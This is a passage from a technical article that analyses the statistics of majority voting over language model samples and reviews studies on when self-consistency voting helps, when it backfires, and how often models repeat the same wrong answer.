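A calculation gives the number of samples that such a vote needs. Let a be the probability of the right answer and b that of one rival, with a larger than b. Score each sample +1 if it is right, −1 if it gives the rival answer and 0 otherwise, and let S be the total over k samples. The rival draws level or wins only if S ≤ 0. For any number s above 1, the quantity s⁻ˢ (with the total S in the exponent) is always positive and is at least 1 whenever S ≤ 0, so the probability that S ≤ 0 cannot exceed its expected value. Since the samples are independent, that expected value is a product of k equal factors:

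$$\Pr[S\le 0]\le\left(\frac{a}{s}+bs+1-a-b\right)^k$$

The right-hand side is smallest at s = √(a/b), where the first two terms both equal √(ab). This gives

$$\Pr[S\le 0]\le\left(1-(\sqrt a-\sqrt b)^2\right)^k$$

*Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves this bound and sums it over all the rival answers. With only two answers, the bound reduces to the earlier majority-vote bound, (1 − 4g²)^(k/2).

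For the question with a = 0.3 and seven rivals at 0.1, each factor is 0.9464. The error is at most 7 × 0.9464ᵏ, which falls below 1% at 119 samples. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) uses a simpler bound for each rival, exp(−k(a − b)²/2), which depends only on the gap a − b. That bound would require 328 samples here. The square-root bound is tighter because a gap of 0.2 between two rare answers is easier to detect than the same gap between two common ones.

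If one of the wrong answers has probability 0.2 and the other five have 0.1 each, the number of samples required rises from 119 to 454. Both figures are conservative, and a normal approximation gives about 80 and 270. Bay and Yearick suggest that voting stops helping after on the order of 1/Σp² samples, where the sum runs over the probabilities of all the answers. That is about 6 for both questions, far too few to separate the right answer from the wrong ones. Their formula measures how many answers the model spreads its samples over, but the number of samples the vote needs depends on the gap between the two most likely answers.

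The bound also applies when the wrong answer is more likely. On the question where the right answer has probability 0.4 and the wrong answer 0.6, a vote over k samples returns the right answer with probability at most 0.9798ᵏ, which is below 1% once k reaches 226.

### Several failures in a row

A user who gets a wrong answer may simply ask again. On input x, all k attempts fail with probability p(x)ᵏ, so over randomly drawn inputs the chance is the average of p(x)ᵏ. If m is the average failure rate, then

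$$\mathbb E_x\!\left[p(x)^k\right]\ge m^k$$

For k = 2, the difference between the two sides is the variance of p(x). For larger k, the inequality holds because the curve pᵏ bends upwards, so inputs with high failure rates raise the average more than those with low rates reduce it. For k above 1, the two sides are equal only if p(x) is the same on essentially every input. The Eckhardt–Lee model of separately written programs uses the same kind of average.

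The probability that three attempts on one input all fail is 0.1% in the even system, 5.8% in the mixed system and 10% in the concentrated system. Cubing the average failure rate would underestimate this probability in the mixed system by a factor of 58.

Unanimity is therefore weaker evidence when the failure rate differs between inputs. If three samples agree on a yes-or-no question, their answer is wrong with probability 0.14% in the even system, 6.5% in the mixed system and 10% in the concentrated one. Dietrich and List reach the same conclusion about juries. If guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand and the evidence points the right way in 90% of cases of each kind, a unanimous guilty verdict cannot raise the probability of guilt above 90%, however large the jury, so a court that required 95% could not convict on that verdict.

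Real failure rates usually vary more smoothly than in these examples. A common model is the *beta distribution*, whose density is proportional to p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1) for two positive parameters α and β. When both are large, the failure rates cluster around their mean, α/(α + β). When both are below 1, most inputs have failure rates near 0 or near 1. The chance of k failures in a row is

$$\mathbb E_x\!\left[p(x)^k\right]=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}\cdot\frac{\alpha+1}{\alpha+\beta+1}\cdots\frac{\alpha+k-1}{\alpha+\beta+k-1}$$

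Each factor is the chance that the next attempt fails after all the earlier ones have failed. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, the average failure rate is 10%, but a second attempt fails 55% of the time after one failure, and a third fails 70% of the time after two. Ten attempts all fail with probability 1.3%, compared with one in ten billion in the even system. A majority vote over three attempts lowers the error from 10% to 8.8%, and no number of attempts brings it below about 7.7%.

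The chance that every attempt fails is also one minus the coverage at k samples. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) uses this average to explain why coverage often follows a power law in k, although the chance of missing falls exponentially on each question. The beta distribution gives no weight to inputs with p(x) exactly 1, so it optimistically predicts that enough attempts will succeed on any input. If the model always fails on 5% of inputs, the average chance of k failures in a row never drops below 5%, and a curve fitted to a few runs per question may not show this limit.

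### The effective number of runs

Statisticians summarise the spread of p(x) with the *intraclass correlation*, which is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs on the same randomly drawn input. Its value is

$$r=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p(x))}{m(1-m)}$$

The value of r is 0 for the even system, 0.62 for the mixed one and 1 for the concentrated one. For a beta distribution, r = 1/(α + β + 1), which is 0.5 in the example above.

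As with the coins in the jar, this correlation arises from the random choice of input. Bay and Yearick checked this by comparing five sessions of 256 answers to each problem. A problem's success rate varied between sessions by little more than sampling noise, and the remaining correlation was about 0.0007. When they pooled all the problems, the correlation was 0.40.

Suppose a tester draws one input, runs it k times and uses the share of failures to estimate the average failure rate. The variance of that estimate is m(1 − m)/k plus a contribution from each pair of runs, which together equal m(1 − m) divided by

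$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

This is the *effective number of runs*. Survey researchers derived it for people in the same household, who tend to give similar answers. The effective number levels off at 1/r as k grows. If r = 0.4, ten runs of one input are worth about 2.2 runs of different inputs, and a million are worth about 2.5.

Bay and Yearick warn against concluding from this that a vote over a million samples is only as good as a vote over two or three independent ones. The three systems below, which all have an average failure rate of 10% and r = 0.4, show why.

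| Failure rates | Three votes | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 21.7% of inputs fail 46% of the time, the rest never | 9.6% | 0% |
| 4.3% of inputs always fail, the rest 6% of the time | 5.2% | 4.3% |
| 12.6% of inputs fail 60% of the time, the rest 2.8% of the time | 8.4% | 12.6% |

Voting eventually removes every error in the first row, but the majority-vote bound falls below 1% only after about 1,440 samples because the margin is only four percentage points. In the last row, a vote of three has a lower error rate than a single sample, but a very large vote has a higher one. The effective number of runs is the same in all three rows because r depends only on the mean and variance of p(x). The error rate approached as the number of samples grows depends on how many inputs have p(x) above one half.

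A tester who runs every question twice can estimate the average failure rate and r, but can't distinguish the three systems, because all of them fail twice in a row on 4.6% of inputs. To predict the effect of voting, the tester needs enough runs per question to tell whether each failure rate is above or below one half or, when there are many possible answers, which answer is most common.

### The error bar of a benchmark

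The effective number of runs applies to benchmark scores because a score is an average, not a vote. With n questions and k samples per question, the variance of the estimated failure rate is m(1 − m)/(n·k_eff). Zhang and colleagues give the same formula, with σ²/(μ − μ²) in place of r. It has two terms, and extra samples per question again shrink only one of them.

Suppose a model answers an average of 27% of the questions in a 500-question benchmark correctly, with r = 0.4, close to what Bay and Yearick measured for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

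| Samples per question | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.99 |
| 2 | 1.66 |
| 4 | 1.47 |
| 16 | 1.31 |
| 256 | 1.26 |

The last row takes 128,000 answers, but one answer to each of 1,250 different questions would give the same precision. Bay and Yearick also calculated r for two larger Llama 3 models on two sets of mathematics problems, using logs with 10,000 answers per problem. r was between 0.41 and 0.61, so 10,000 answers to one problem gave as precise an estimate of the average score as 1.6 to 2.5 answers to different problems would.

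These figures treat the questions as a random sample of those that users might ask. If someone wants only the model's average score on those 500 questions, differences between questions are not a source of error, and extra samples keep narrowing the error bar towards zero. The narrower bar is correct, but it applies only to those 500 questions.

### At least one failure in k uses

For some systems a single failure is enough to do harm, and what matters is the chance of any failure over a period of use. If every use fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in k uses is

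$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If failures are independent, a system that fails 1% of the time has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 uses. For a failure rate p and k uses, this chance is never above kp, and it is close to kp when kp is small. To keep it below 5% over 1,000 uses, p has to be about 1 in 20,000 or lower.

The right value of p depends on where the inputs come from. If each use brings a new input, drawn independently from the same distribution, p is the average failure rate and the spread of p(x) makes no difference. The even, mixed and concentrated systems all have a 65% chance of failing at least once on ten new inputs. If the same input is used ten times, the chance stays at 65% for the even system but drops to 32% for the mixed system and 10% for the concentrated one. When attempts repeat the same input, an uneven spread makes it more likely that all of them fail and less likely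 that at least one does. All three systems average one failure in ten uses in either case, but the concentrated system's failures all fall on the same tenth of the inputs.

The same formula is the basis of a well-known argument that language models cannot write long texts reliably. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-token reply has only a 37% chance of containing no errors, and the chance is lower for longer replies. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) object that the error rate differs between tokens. Citing others' measurements, they argue that only 5% to 10% of tokens depend heavily on distant context and that most serious errors occur in those tokens.

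Uneven error rates alone do not make the reply reliable. If ten of the 100 tokens are each wrong 10% of the time and the other 90 never are, the average error rate is still 1%, and with independent errors the reply is right only 35% of the time. Arbuzov and colleagues predict the slower decay because they also hypothesize that the number of error-prone tokens grows more slowly than the length of the text. They acknowledge that nobody has measured that number and the two error rates together on a single benchmark.

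## Experiments that vote over many samples from one model

How much voting helps depends on how often the most common answer is right, which varies by model and benchmark. Researchers have measured this mostly on mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions, where a program can check whether two answers match.

### The first self-consistency experiments

Wang, Wei and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). For arithmetic, they gave the model eight problems with hand-written solutions, followed by a new problem. The model wrote 40 solutions to the new problem, a program extracted the number after the words "The answer is" in each, and the most frequent number became the final answer. They ran this procedure ten times and averaged the results.

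On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, Google's PaLM-540B answered 56.5% of the questions correctly with greedy decoding and 74.4% with a vote over 40 samples. Voting cut the number of errors by about 41%. In one problem, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the task is to find the distance between the stops. The greedy solution subtracted 20 from 60 but not the last 15 miles, and gave 40. Two sampled solutions reached the correct answer, 25, by different methods.

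Voting improved the GSM8K score of every model in the study. Scores rose from 4.1% to 7.3% for UL2-20B, the smallest model, and from 60.1% to 78.0% for a version of GPT-3. In the paper's plot of LaMDA-137B's accuracy against the number of samples, most of the gain came within the first five or ten samples.

These gains are over greedy decoding, which can be more accurate than a single random sample. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, UL2 was right 23.6% of the time with greedy decoding and 19.7% of the time with a single sample. A vote over ten samples reached 25.3%, but part of that improvement over a single sample made up for the accuracy lost to random sampling.

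Voting made little or no difference on some tasks. When UL2 had to say whether a coin was still heads up after a few flips, it was right 50.4% of the time with greedy decoding and 50.5% with voting. LaMDA's accuracy stayed at 8.2% when it had to join the last letters of four words.

### Accuracy that rises and then falls

In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) tested much larger votes. They collected 400 answers from GPT-3.5 to each question in four multiple-choice benchmarks, then simulated votes by drawing from those answers. On AVeriTeC, a set of 500 claims that the model had to classify as supported, refuted, disputed or lacking evidence, average accuracy rose and then fell as the vote grew from 2 to 1,000 samples.

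Chen and colleagues separated the questions by whether the model's most common answer was right. As the vote included more samples, accuracy rose in the group where it was right and fell in the other. For one claim, the model gave the right verdict 67% of the time, so a vote over many samples was right. For another, it gave the right verdict 34% of the time and one wrong verdict 56% of the time. The square-root bound from the previous section implies that a vote over 167 samples would return the right verdict on the second claim less than 1% of the time.

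Two opposing trends could still add up to a steady rise or a steady fall. To see when the direction changes, take questions with two possible answers and let q be the chance that a sample is right. Suppose a vote has 2M − 1 samples and someone adds two more. The result changes only if one answer led by a single vote and both new samples go to the other answer. The probability that a wrong result becomes right, minus the probability that a right result becomes wrong, is

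$$\binom{2M-1}{M}\,\bigl(q(1-q)\bigr)^{M}\,(2q-1)$$

The last factor is positive when the modal answer is right and negative when it is wrong. The middle factor shrinks as votes are added, fastest when q is far from one half. The first few votes therefore settle the questions on which the model strongly favours one answer, while later votes mostly affect the close ones. If the model is usually right on the first group and slightly more often wrong than right on the close ones, accuracy rises and then falls.

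The next table applies this to one of the mixtures Chen and colleagues simulated, in which the model is right 85% of the time on 60% of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest.

| Votes | Accuracy on the 85% questions | Accuracy on the 40% questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 40.0% | 67.0% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 35.2% | 70.4% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 31.7% | 71.1% |
| 15 | 99.9% | 21.3% | 68.5% |
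| Limit | 100% | 0% | 60.0% |

Average accuracy is highest with five votes here, and with 21 or more votes it is lower than with a single answer. Accuracy can also fall first and then rise. If the model is right 65% of the time on half the questions and 10% of the time on the other half, average accuracy falls from 37.5% with a single answer to 37.3% with three votes, then rises towards 50% as more votes are added.

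Chen and colleagues propose estimating the best number of votes from a small set of questions. In their simulations, the estimate matched the best number for all 15 mixtures they tried. But the method requires questions with known answers, and it uses the same number of votes for the whole benchmark, so it can't avoid the losses on individual questions. Their experiments on real questions also used a temperature of 0.1, which leaves little sampling randomness for a vote to average out.

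### Votes on graduate-level science questions

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) counted the questions that voting harms. The benchmark was GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level, four-option questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each question at least 64 times at a temperature of 0.7. Bahuguna used 47 of the questions to form hypotheses and published the predictions before analysing the other 151.

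A question "backfires" if a vote over 64 samples is less accurate on it than a single sample. Bahuguna predicted that at least a third of the 151 questions would backfire, and 60.3% did for Qwen and 65.6% for Llama. Average accuracy over the full set still rose slightly.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy, vote of 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
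| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Largest loss on one question, percentage points | 47 | 46 |
| Largest gain on one question, percentage points | 66 | 70 |

The share of harmed questions overstates how much harm voting does. Llama produced exactly 64 samples per question, so a vote of 64 uses them all and has one fixed result. The vote was right on 62 questions and wrong on 136. The 65.7% counted as harmed are the 130 of those 136 questions on which at least one sample was right, because a single sample then had some chance of success and the vote had none. A question counts as harmed even if only one of its 64 samples was right, and with four options, a model that often guesses will produce a few right answers to almost any question. The backfire rate is therefore close to the vote's ordinary error rate.

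The average could rise because voting lost less accuracy on each harmed question than it gained on each of the others. Bahuguna calculates the accuracy of an ideal rule that uses the right answers to choose the better of a single sample and a vote of 64 for each question. It reaches 46.2% for Qwen, 9.3 points above the vote. Losses on the harmed questions must therefore have lowered Qwen's average accuracy by 9.3 points, or about 16 points per harmed question. The remaining questions gained about 28 points each. For Llama, the same calculation gives an average loss of about 15 points and an average gain of about 40.

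Qwen's improvement also depends on the choice of questions. On the 151 questions that Bahuguna held back, its accuracy was 31.8% with either one sample or 64 votes. The entire improvement came from the other 47, which were easier. Llama improved from 25.2% to 30.5% on the 151, but its accuracy with one sample was barely better than random guessing.

Chemistry had the highest backfire rate for both models, 66.7% for Qwen and 68.8% for Llama. GPQA's wrong options are designed to be plausible, and Bahuguna suggests that this makes it easier for a model to settle on one of them. Small models on GPQA are an unfavourable case for voting, so these percentages shouldn't be assumed to hold for easier questions or stronger models.

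### Predicting which votes will fail

If developers could tell in advance which questions a vote would harm, they could limit voting to the others. Agreement among the samples is an obvious signal. Wang and colleagues found that it correlated closely with accuracy on GSM8K, but it was much less informative for Bahuguna's models.

| Share of samples giving the most common answer | Qwen: questions | Qwen: most common answer right | Llama: questions | Llama: most common answer right |
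|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 56 | 33.9% | 79 | 30.4% |
| 50% to 75% | 83 | 27.7% | 84 | 33.3% |
| 75% to 100% | 59 | 52.5% | 35 | 28.6% |

At least three quarters of Llama's samples agreed on 35 questions, but the answer they agreed on was right for only 10 of them. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites a similar result for a larger commercial model. In a study by Ding, GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA Diamond questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed, although the data came from students' separate runs and the exact model version was not recorded.

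Bahuguna tested a rule that drew eight samples and accepted their most common answer if at least six agreed. Otherwise, it took a vote over 64 samples. Accuracy was 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, each about 0.1 percentage points below voting over 64 samples on every question. None of the 22 settings tested did meaningfully better. The six-of-eight rule could hardly have raised accuracy, because when six of eight samples agree, a vote over 64 will usually return the same answer. It used fewer samples, averaging 40 per question for Qwen and 46 for Llama.

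A second rule used token entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. If the average entropy of four samples was below a threshold, the rule accepted their most common answer, and otherwise it took the larger vote. This changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points on the 151 questions, even though Bahuguna chose the threshold on those same questions. In a later run with Qwen, the average solution was 602 tokens long and only one of those tokens was the answer letter, so the average entropy mostly measured how predictable the prose was.

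Bahuguna then considered only the answer letter and compared the probability of Qwen's choice with that of the next most probable option. Even when a sample's answer differed from the most common one, the odds in favour of its letter were typically at least 780 million to one. Across the whole benchmark, 82.0% of right samples and 76.2% of wrong ones had odds above about 22,000 to one, so the odds give a little information about which questions the model can answer. Within a single question, however, right samples did not have detectably higher odds than wrong ones.

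A likely reason is that the reasoning has already determined the answer by the time the model writes the letter. In the earlier example of a model that chooses between methods A and B, the important randomness is in the choice of method. Once the model has worked through method B, the last token is nearly certain. Bahuguna presents this explanation as an inference and did not build a voting rule from the odds. A workshop accepted the first version of the paper, but no reviewer saw the later analysis of answer letters.

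The paper does not explain why agreement failed or settle whether the results hold for reasoning models, which developers train to write long solutions before they answer. Bahuguna tried three such models through paid services. One was unavailable, one answered too rarely within a comparable token limit, and one used up limits of 2,048 and 4,096 tokens without giving an answer.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

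Comparisons between reasoning models and other models are hard to interpret because the models usually also differ in size and training data. Althoubi avoids this problem with Qwen3, an open model that can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning, using the same weights. Althoubi tested the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions in each mode, together with two Olmo models that reason and two Gemma models that do not. Each of these eight configurations answered 1,171 questions eight times, for a total of 74,944 samples, half of them from Qwen3.

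The study's main measure is the *collision index*, the probability that two wrong samples for the same question give the same wrong answer. If n samples are wrong and n_a of them give the wrong answer a, the index is

$$C=\sum_a\frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

In the first section's table, the five wrong samples for the question about squares on a board were 16, 16, 17, 25 and 29. Only one of their ten pairs matches, so the index C is 0.1. For the question about the ball, all six wrong samples were 10, so all 15 pairs match and C is 1. A higher C makes it harder for the correct answer to win the vote.

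The table gives the index for the Qwen3 models, averaged over the questions with at least two wrong samples. It also gives the share of all questions in what Althoubi calls the "danger zone", where fewer than half the samples were right.

| Benchmark and model size | Collision index, reasoning off | Collision index, reasoning on | Danger zone, off | Danger zone, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, 8B | 0.379 | 0.509 | 11.4% | 3.4% |
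| MATH-500, 32B | 0.297 | 0.487 | 11.8% | 3.0% |
| AIME, 8B | 0.141 | 0.263 | 79.8% | 17.0% |
| AIME, 32B | 0.096 | 0.193 | 78.7% | 13.9% |
| AMC, 8B | 0.218 | 0.253 | 30.5% | 6.0% |
| AMC, 32B | 0.163 | 0.594 | 31.4% | 4.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, 8B | 0.650 | 0.771 | 47.0% | 33.9% |
| GPQA Diamond, 32B | 0.609 | 0.744 | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| MMLU-Pro, 8B | 0.601 | 0.748 | 21.4% | 15.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, 32B | 0.590 | 0.771 | 18.6% | 11.4% |

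MATH-500, AIME and AMC contain open-ended mathematics problems, while GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro are multiple choice. Wrong answers coincided more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of ten increases would be about one in 1,000. However, the comparisons are not fully independent, because they come from only two sets of weights. Four of the ten differences are also too uncertain to rule out zero individually.

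The index might be higher with reasoning on simply because reasoning leaves only the hardest questions, where errors coincide anyway. On MATH-500, for example, the 8B model made at least two errors on 117 questions with reasoning off but on only 25 with it on. To test this explanation, Althoubi repeated the comparison using only questions on which both modes made at least two errors. One of the ten comparisons had too few such questions. In the other nine, the index was still higher with reasoning on, by a median of 0.124, compared with 0.133 before this restriction.

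The kind of question affects the index at least as much as the reasoning mode does. A four-option question has only three wrong answers, so two wrong answers match a third of the time even when errors are spread evenly. On AIME, where the answer can be any of many numbers, two wrong answers from the reasoning mode matched only 19% to 26% of the time. Voting therefore looks worse on GPQA's four-option questions than it would on open-ended mathematics.

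Reasoning also made the models more accurate. The danger zone shrank in every comparison, from an average of 36.9% of questions to 13.6%. This measure includes questions that no vote could have answered correctly because all eight samples were wrong, so its fall mostly reflects higher accuracy.

One of the two effects of reasoning increases the benefit of voting, and the other reduces it. On MATH-500, they nearly cancelled out, so voting removed almost the same share of errors with reasoning as without it.

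| Model | Reasoning | One sample | Vote of eight | Share of errors removed | Average tokens per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 84.4% | 89.4% | 32% | 1,200 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 94.8% | 96.4% | 31% | 5,251 |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 85.4% | 89.8% | 30% | 878 |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 95.8% | 97.0% | 29% | 4,376 |

Voting added three to four times as many percentage points of accuracy with reasoning off as with it on, but only because there were more errors to remove. Across all eight configurations, voting removed an average of 25.0% of the errors on MATH-500 for those that reason and 24.9% for those that don't. On the other four benchmarks, it removed an average of 16.3% for those that reason and 9.1% for those that don't. On AIME, a vote of eight samples raised average accuracy by 9.2 points for the reasoning configurations and 4.7 points for the others, so voting can still be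 worthwhile for models that reason.

On MATH-500, reasoning was a better use of computation than voting. One sample from Qwen3-8B with reasoning on was right 94.8% of the time. A vote over eight samples with reasoning off was right 89.4% of the time and used nearly twice as many tokens.

It is less clear whether the extra collisions made the vote less accurate. On questions where some but fewer than half of the samples were right, the vote found the right answer 9.8% of the time with reasoning and 14.4% without it. The difference is in the expected direction, but it could be due to chance because the reasoning configurations left so few such questions.

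Althoubi also presents the collisions as the missing explanation for why agreement failed in Bahuguna's experiments. They can't be the whole explanation, because neither of Bahuguna's models was a reasoning model. In Althoubi's data, agreement was a useful signal on MATH-500. For the Qwen3 models, a right answer had more agreement than a wrong one in 92% to 96% of comparisons, depending on the model and mode. On GPQA Diamond, the figure was 74% to 77%.

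Giving more weight to confident samples did not improve the vote. Wang and colleagues weighted PaLM's solutions by their length-adjusted probability and got 74.1% on GSM8K, against 74.4% for a plain vote. Althoubi compared seven weighting methods across the eight configurations and five benchmarks, 280 combinations in all, and none was significantly better than a plain vote after correction for the number of tests. Weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time.

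### Results from stronger models

PaLM made plenty of errors for voting to correct. Loo (2025) argues in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* that newer models make too few to justify the extra samples. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 98% of MATH-500 questions correctly with one sample, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15. Even with 20 samples, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained only 0.4 points on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. On MATH-500, its accuracy peaked at about ten samples and dipped slightly after 15.

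Loo's figures for the larger model can also be read more favourably, since the gain of 1.6 points means that voting removed four fifths of the remaining errors, a larger share than in any of the experiments above. But very few questions are involved, and 15 samples use about 15 times as many tokens as one. Whether the gain justifies the extra tokens depends on how serious a wrong answer would be.

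Loo attributes Flash-Lite's dip to noise from extra samples. In a counted vote, a lasting decline would have to come from questions where the model's most likely answer is wrong. Loo instead had a second model read the solutions and choose the most consistent answer, and that model may have had more trouble with a longer list. The dip could also be chance, because Flash-Lite was tested on only 250 questions, so each one is worth 0.4 points.

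In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) gave three open reasoning models, with between 8 and 30 billion parameters, 150 questions from mathematics contests held in 2025 and 2026. A vote over 16 samples was right 78.4% of the time on average. The paper's main results do not include the accuracy of a single sample, so the gain from voting cannot be calculated from them.

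They also tested whether more samples from the same model could correct the vote. They drew eight more and changed the answer only if at least five agreed on a different one. This corrected few errors, and when they required seven or eight to agree, no answers changed. On most questions the new samples confirmed the original vote, but where that vote was wrong, they usually did not agree on an answer. Many of these wrong votes therefore had only weak support, unlike the high-agreement errors on GPQA. The right answer was among the original 16 samples in 43% of the wrong votes, so even a perfect checker choosing from those samples could not have corrected the other 57%.

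## Measurements of how often a model repeats the same error

A voting experiment records whether the most common answer was right, but not how often the model repeated a wrong answer. The vote is wrong whether the model makes the same mistake in every sample or in 55% of them, but in the second case the samples disagree. That disagreement might alert a user, and the other samples might include a right answer that a checker could identify. Several studies have therefore measured how often models repeat the same error.

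### Errors that fifteen samples repeat

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked for errors that a model repeats every time it answers the same question. They gave nine open models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, science questions from SciQ and trivia questions from TriviaQA. Whenever greedy decoding produced a wrong answer, they drew 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5. A program treated two answers as the same if each implied the other. An error counted as *self-consistent* if all 15 samples matched the greedy answer and as *inconsistent* otherwise.

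Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of the total. Tan and colleagues suggest that later stages of training or common misconceptions in the training data could be responsible, but did not test either explanation.

Self-consistent errors are a narrower category than repeatable errors. If a model gives the same wrong answer in 80% of its samples, a vote over many samples will return that answer, but all 15 samples will match it only 3.5% of the time, so the error will usually count as inconsistent. If a larger model gives the same wrong answer 99% of the time, all 15 will match in 86% of cases, and the error will usually count as self-consistent. Some of the errors that persisted in larger models may have changed category in this way, making the models' answers more uniform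 without making voting fail on any more questions. The count of inconsistent errors, which fell, likewise includes both scattered errors and repeatable errors that were less uniform.

Temperature also affects how often a model repeats an error. In the first section's two-token example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raised the chance of the more probable token from 75% to 90%. If that token is a wrong answer, the chance that all 15 of 15 samples give it rises from 1.3% to 21%.

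Fifteen identical samples also don't rule out other answers. If the other answers have a combined probability u, the chance that none of them appears in 15 samples is (1 − u)¹⁵. This equals 5% when u is 0.181, so at 95% confidence the other answers could appear up to about 18% of the time. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 identical samples.

The uncertainty hardly matters for a vote, because an answer with an 82% chance of appearing in each sample wins easily. It matters more for a checker, which needs only one right answer among the samples. If the entire remaining 18% belonged to the right answer, another 15 samples would include it at least once with probability 95%.

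### Detectors that look for disagreement

*Semantic entropy*, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a way to flag doubtful answers without knowing the right ones. The software samples several answers, groups them by meaning and calculates

$$H=-\sum_c \hat p_c\ln \hat p_c$$

where p̂_c is the share of samples in group c. Ten samples with one meaning give an entropy of 0, an even split between two meanings gives 0.69, and ten different meanings give 2.30. A high value suggests an error.

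Researchers usually score such detectors by *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. Tan and colleagues calculated AUROC separately for the two kinds of error, with these results for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ.

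| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy of ten samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| The model's own judgement of whether the answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.92 | 0.79 |

For semantic entropy, the drop follows almost directly from how the researchers selected the errors. If every wrong answer in the test has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible value, the detector gives the same score to right answers whose samples all agree and rates all other right answers as more doubtful than the errors. Its AUROC is then half the share of right answers with unanimous samples, which cannot exceed 0.5. The AUROC scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 across four models and both question sets.

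The other detectors do not compare samples, so their results are more informative. The probes are small networks trained to separate right from wrong answers using the language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text. They also did worse on self-consistent errors but remained well above chance, so the activations contain some information about these errors that the samples do not. Adding a probe on the activations of a second model, given the same answer, raised the score from 0.79 to 0.87.

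### Bias and variance over samples

Hägele and colleagues avoid a strict cut-off such as 15 matches out of 15 by splitting the error on each question into bias and variance. For a multiple-choice question, let y be a list of numbers with a 1 for the right option and a 0 for each of the others. Let f be the probabilities that one sample assigns to the options, so that a sample consisting of a single letter puts 1 on that letter. If f̄ is the average of f over all samples, then

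$$\mathbb E\,\lVert y-f\rVert^2=\lVert y-\bar f\rVert^2+\mathbb E\,\lVert f-\bar f\rVert^2$$

The left side is the *Brier score*, a measure of error. On the right, the squared bias measures how far the average sample is from the correct answer, and the variance measures how far individual samples are from that average. If a model chooses correctly between two options 60% of the time, the error is 0.8, of which 0.32 is squared bias and 0.48 is variance. The paper's main measure, *error-incoherence*, is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. Most of the paper's results use a version based on logarithms of probabilities, but the Brier version gave similar trends.

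The researchers collected at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models. Incoherence was higher on questions with longer average reasoning. Questions that need long reasoning are also harder, so they also compared samples with above-median and below-median reasoning length within each question. The longer samples were about as accurate as the shorter ones but had much higher incoherence. The researchers found the same pattern on SWE-bench, where models fix bugs in real software, when they compared runs with more and fewer actions.

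Althoubi's finding that wrong answers coincide more often when reasoning is switched on does not contradict this. Althoubi compared reasoning on with reasoning off, whereas Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter samples within one mode. They also found that a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence on GPQA for every model except Sonnet 4.

One experiment tested the effect of combining samples from o4-mini on GPQA. It used 320 samples per question, and the model was asked for a probability for each option instead of a single letter. These probabilities were averaged over ensembles of E samples, with E up to 32, and ten non-overlapping ensembles of each size were compared. The variance fell as 1/E, while the bias did not change.

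This is what the formula predicts, since averaging E independent samples divides the variance by E and does not change f̄. But the bias that remains after averaging is different from the error that would remain after a vote. Suppose the average probability on the correct one of two options is 60%. A large ensemble still has a squared bias of 0.32, even though its most probable option is always correct. If the average is 40%, the squared bias is 0.72 and the most probable option is always wrong.

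An appendix to the paper gives a decomposition that does match voting. Its bias is 1 if the model's most common answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, so the average bias over questions is the error of a very large plurality vote, apart from ties. Hägele and colleagues did not calculate incoherence from this version because its bias and variance don't sum to the total error over a set of questions. Where the most common answer is wrong, a different answer can only reduce the error, so the variance on those questions has to be subtracted.

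### Incoherence and the value of a vote

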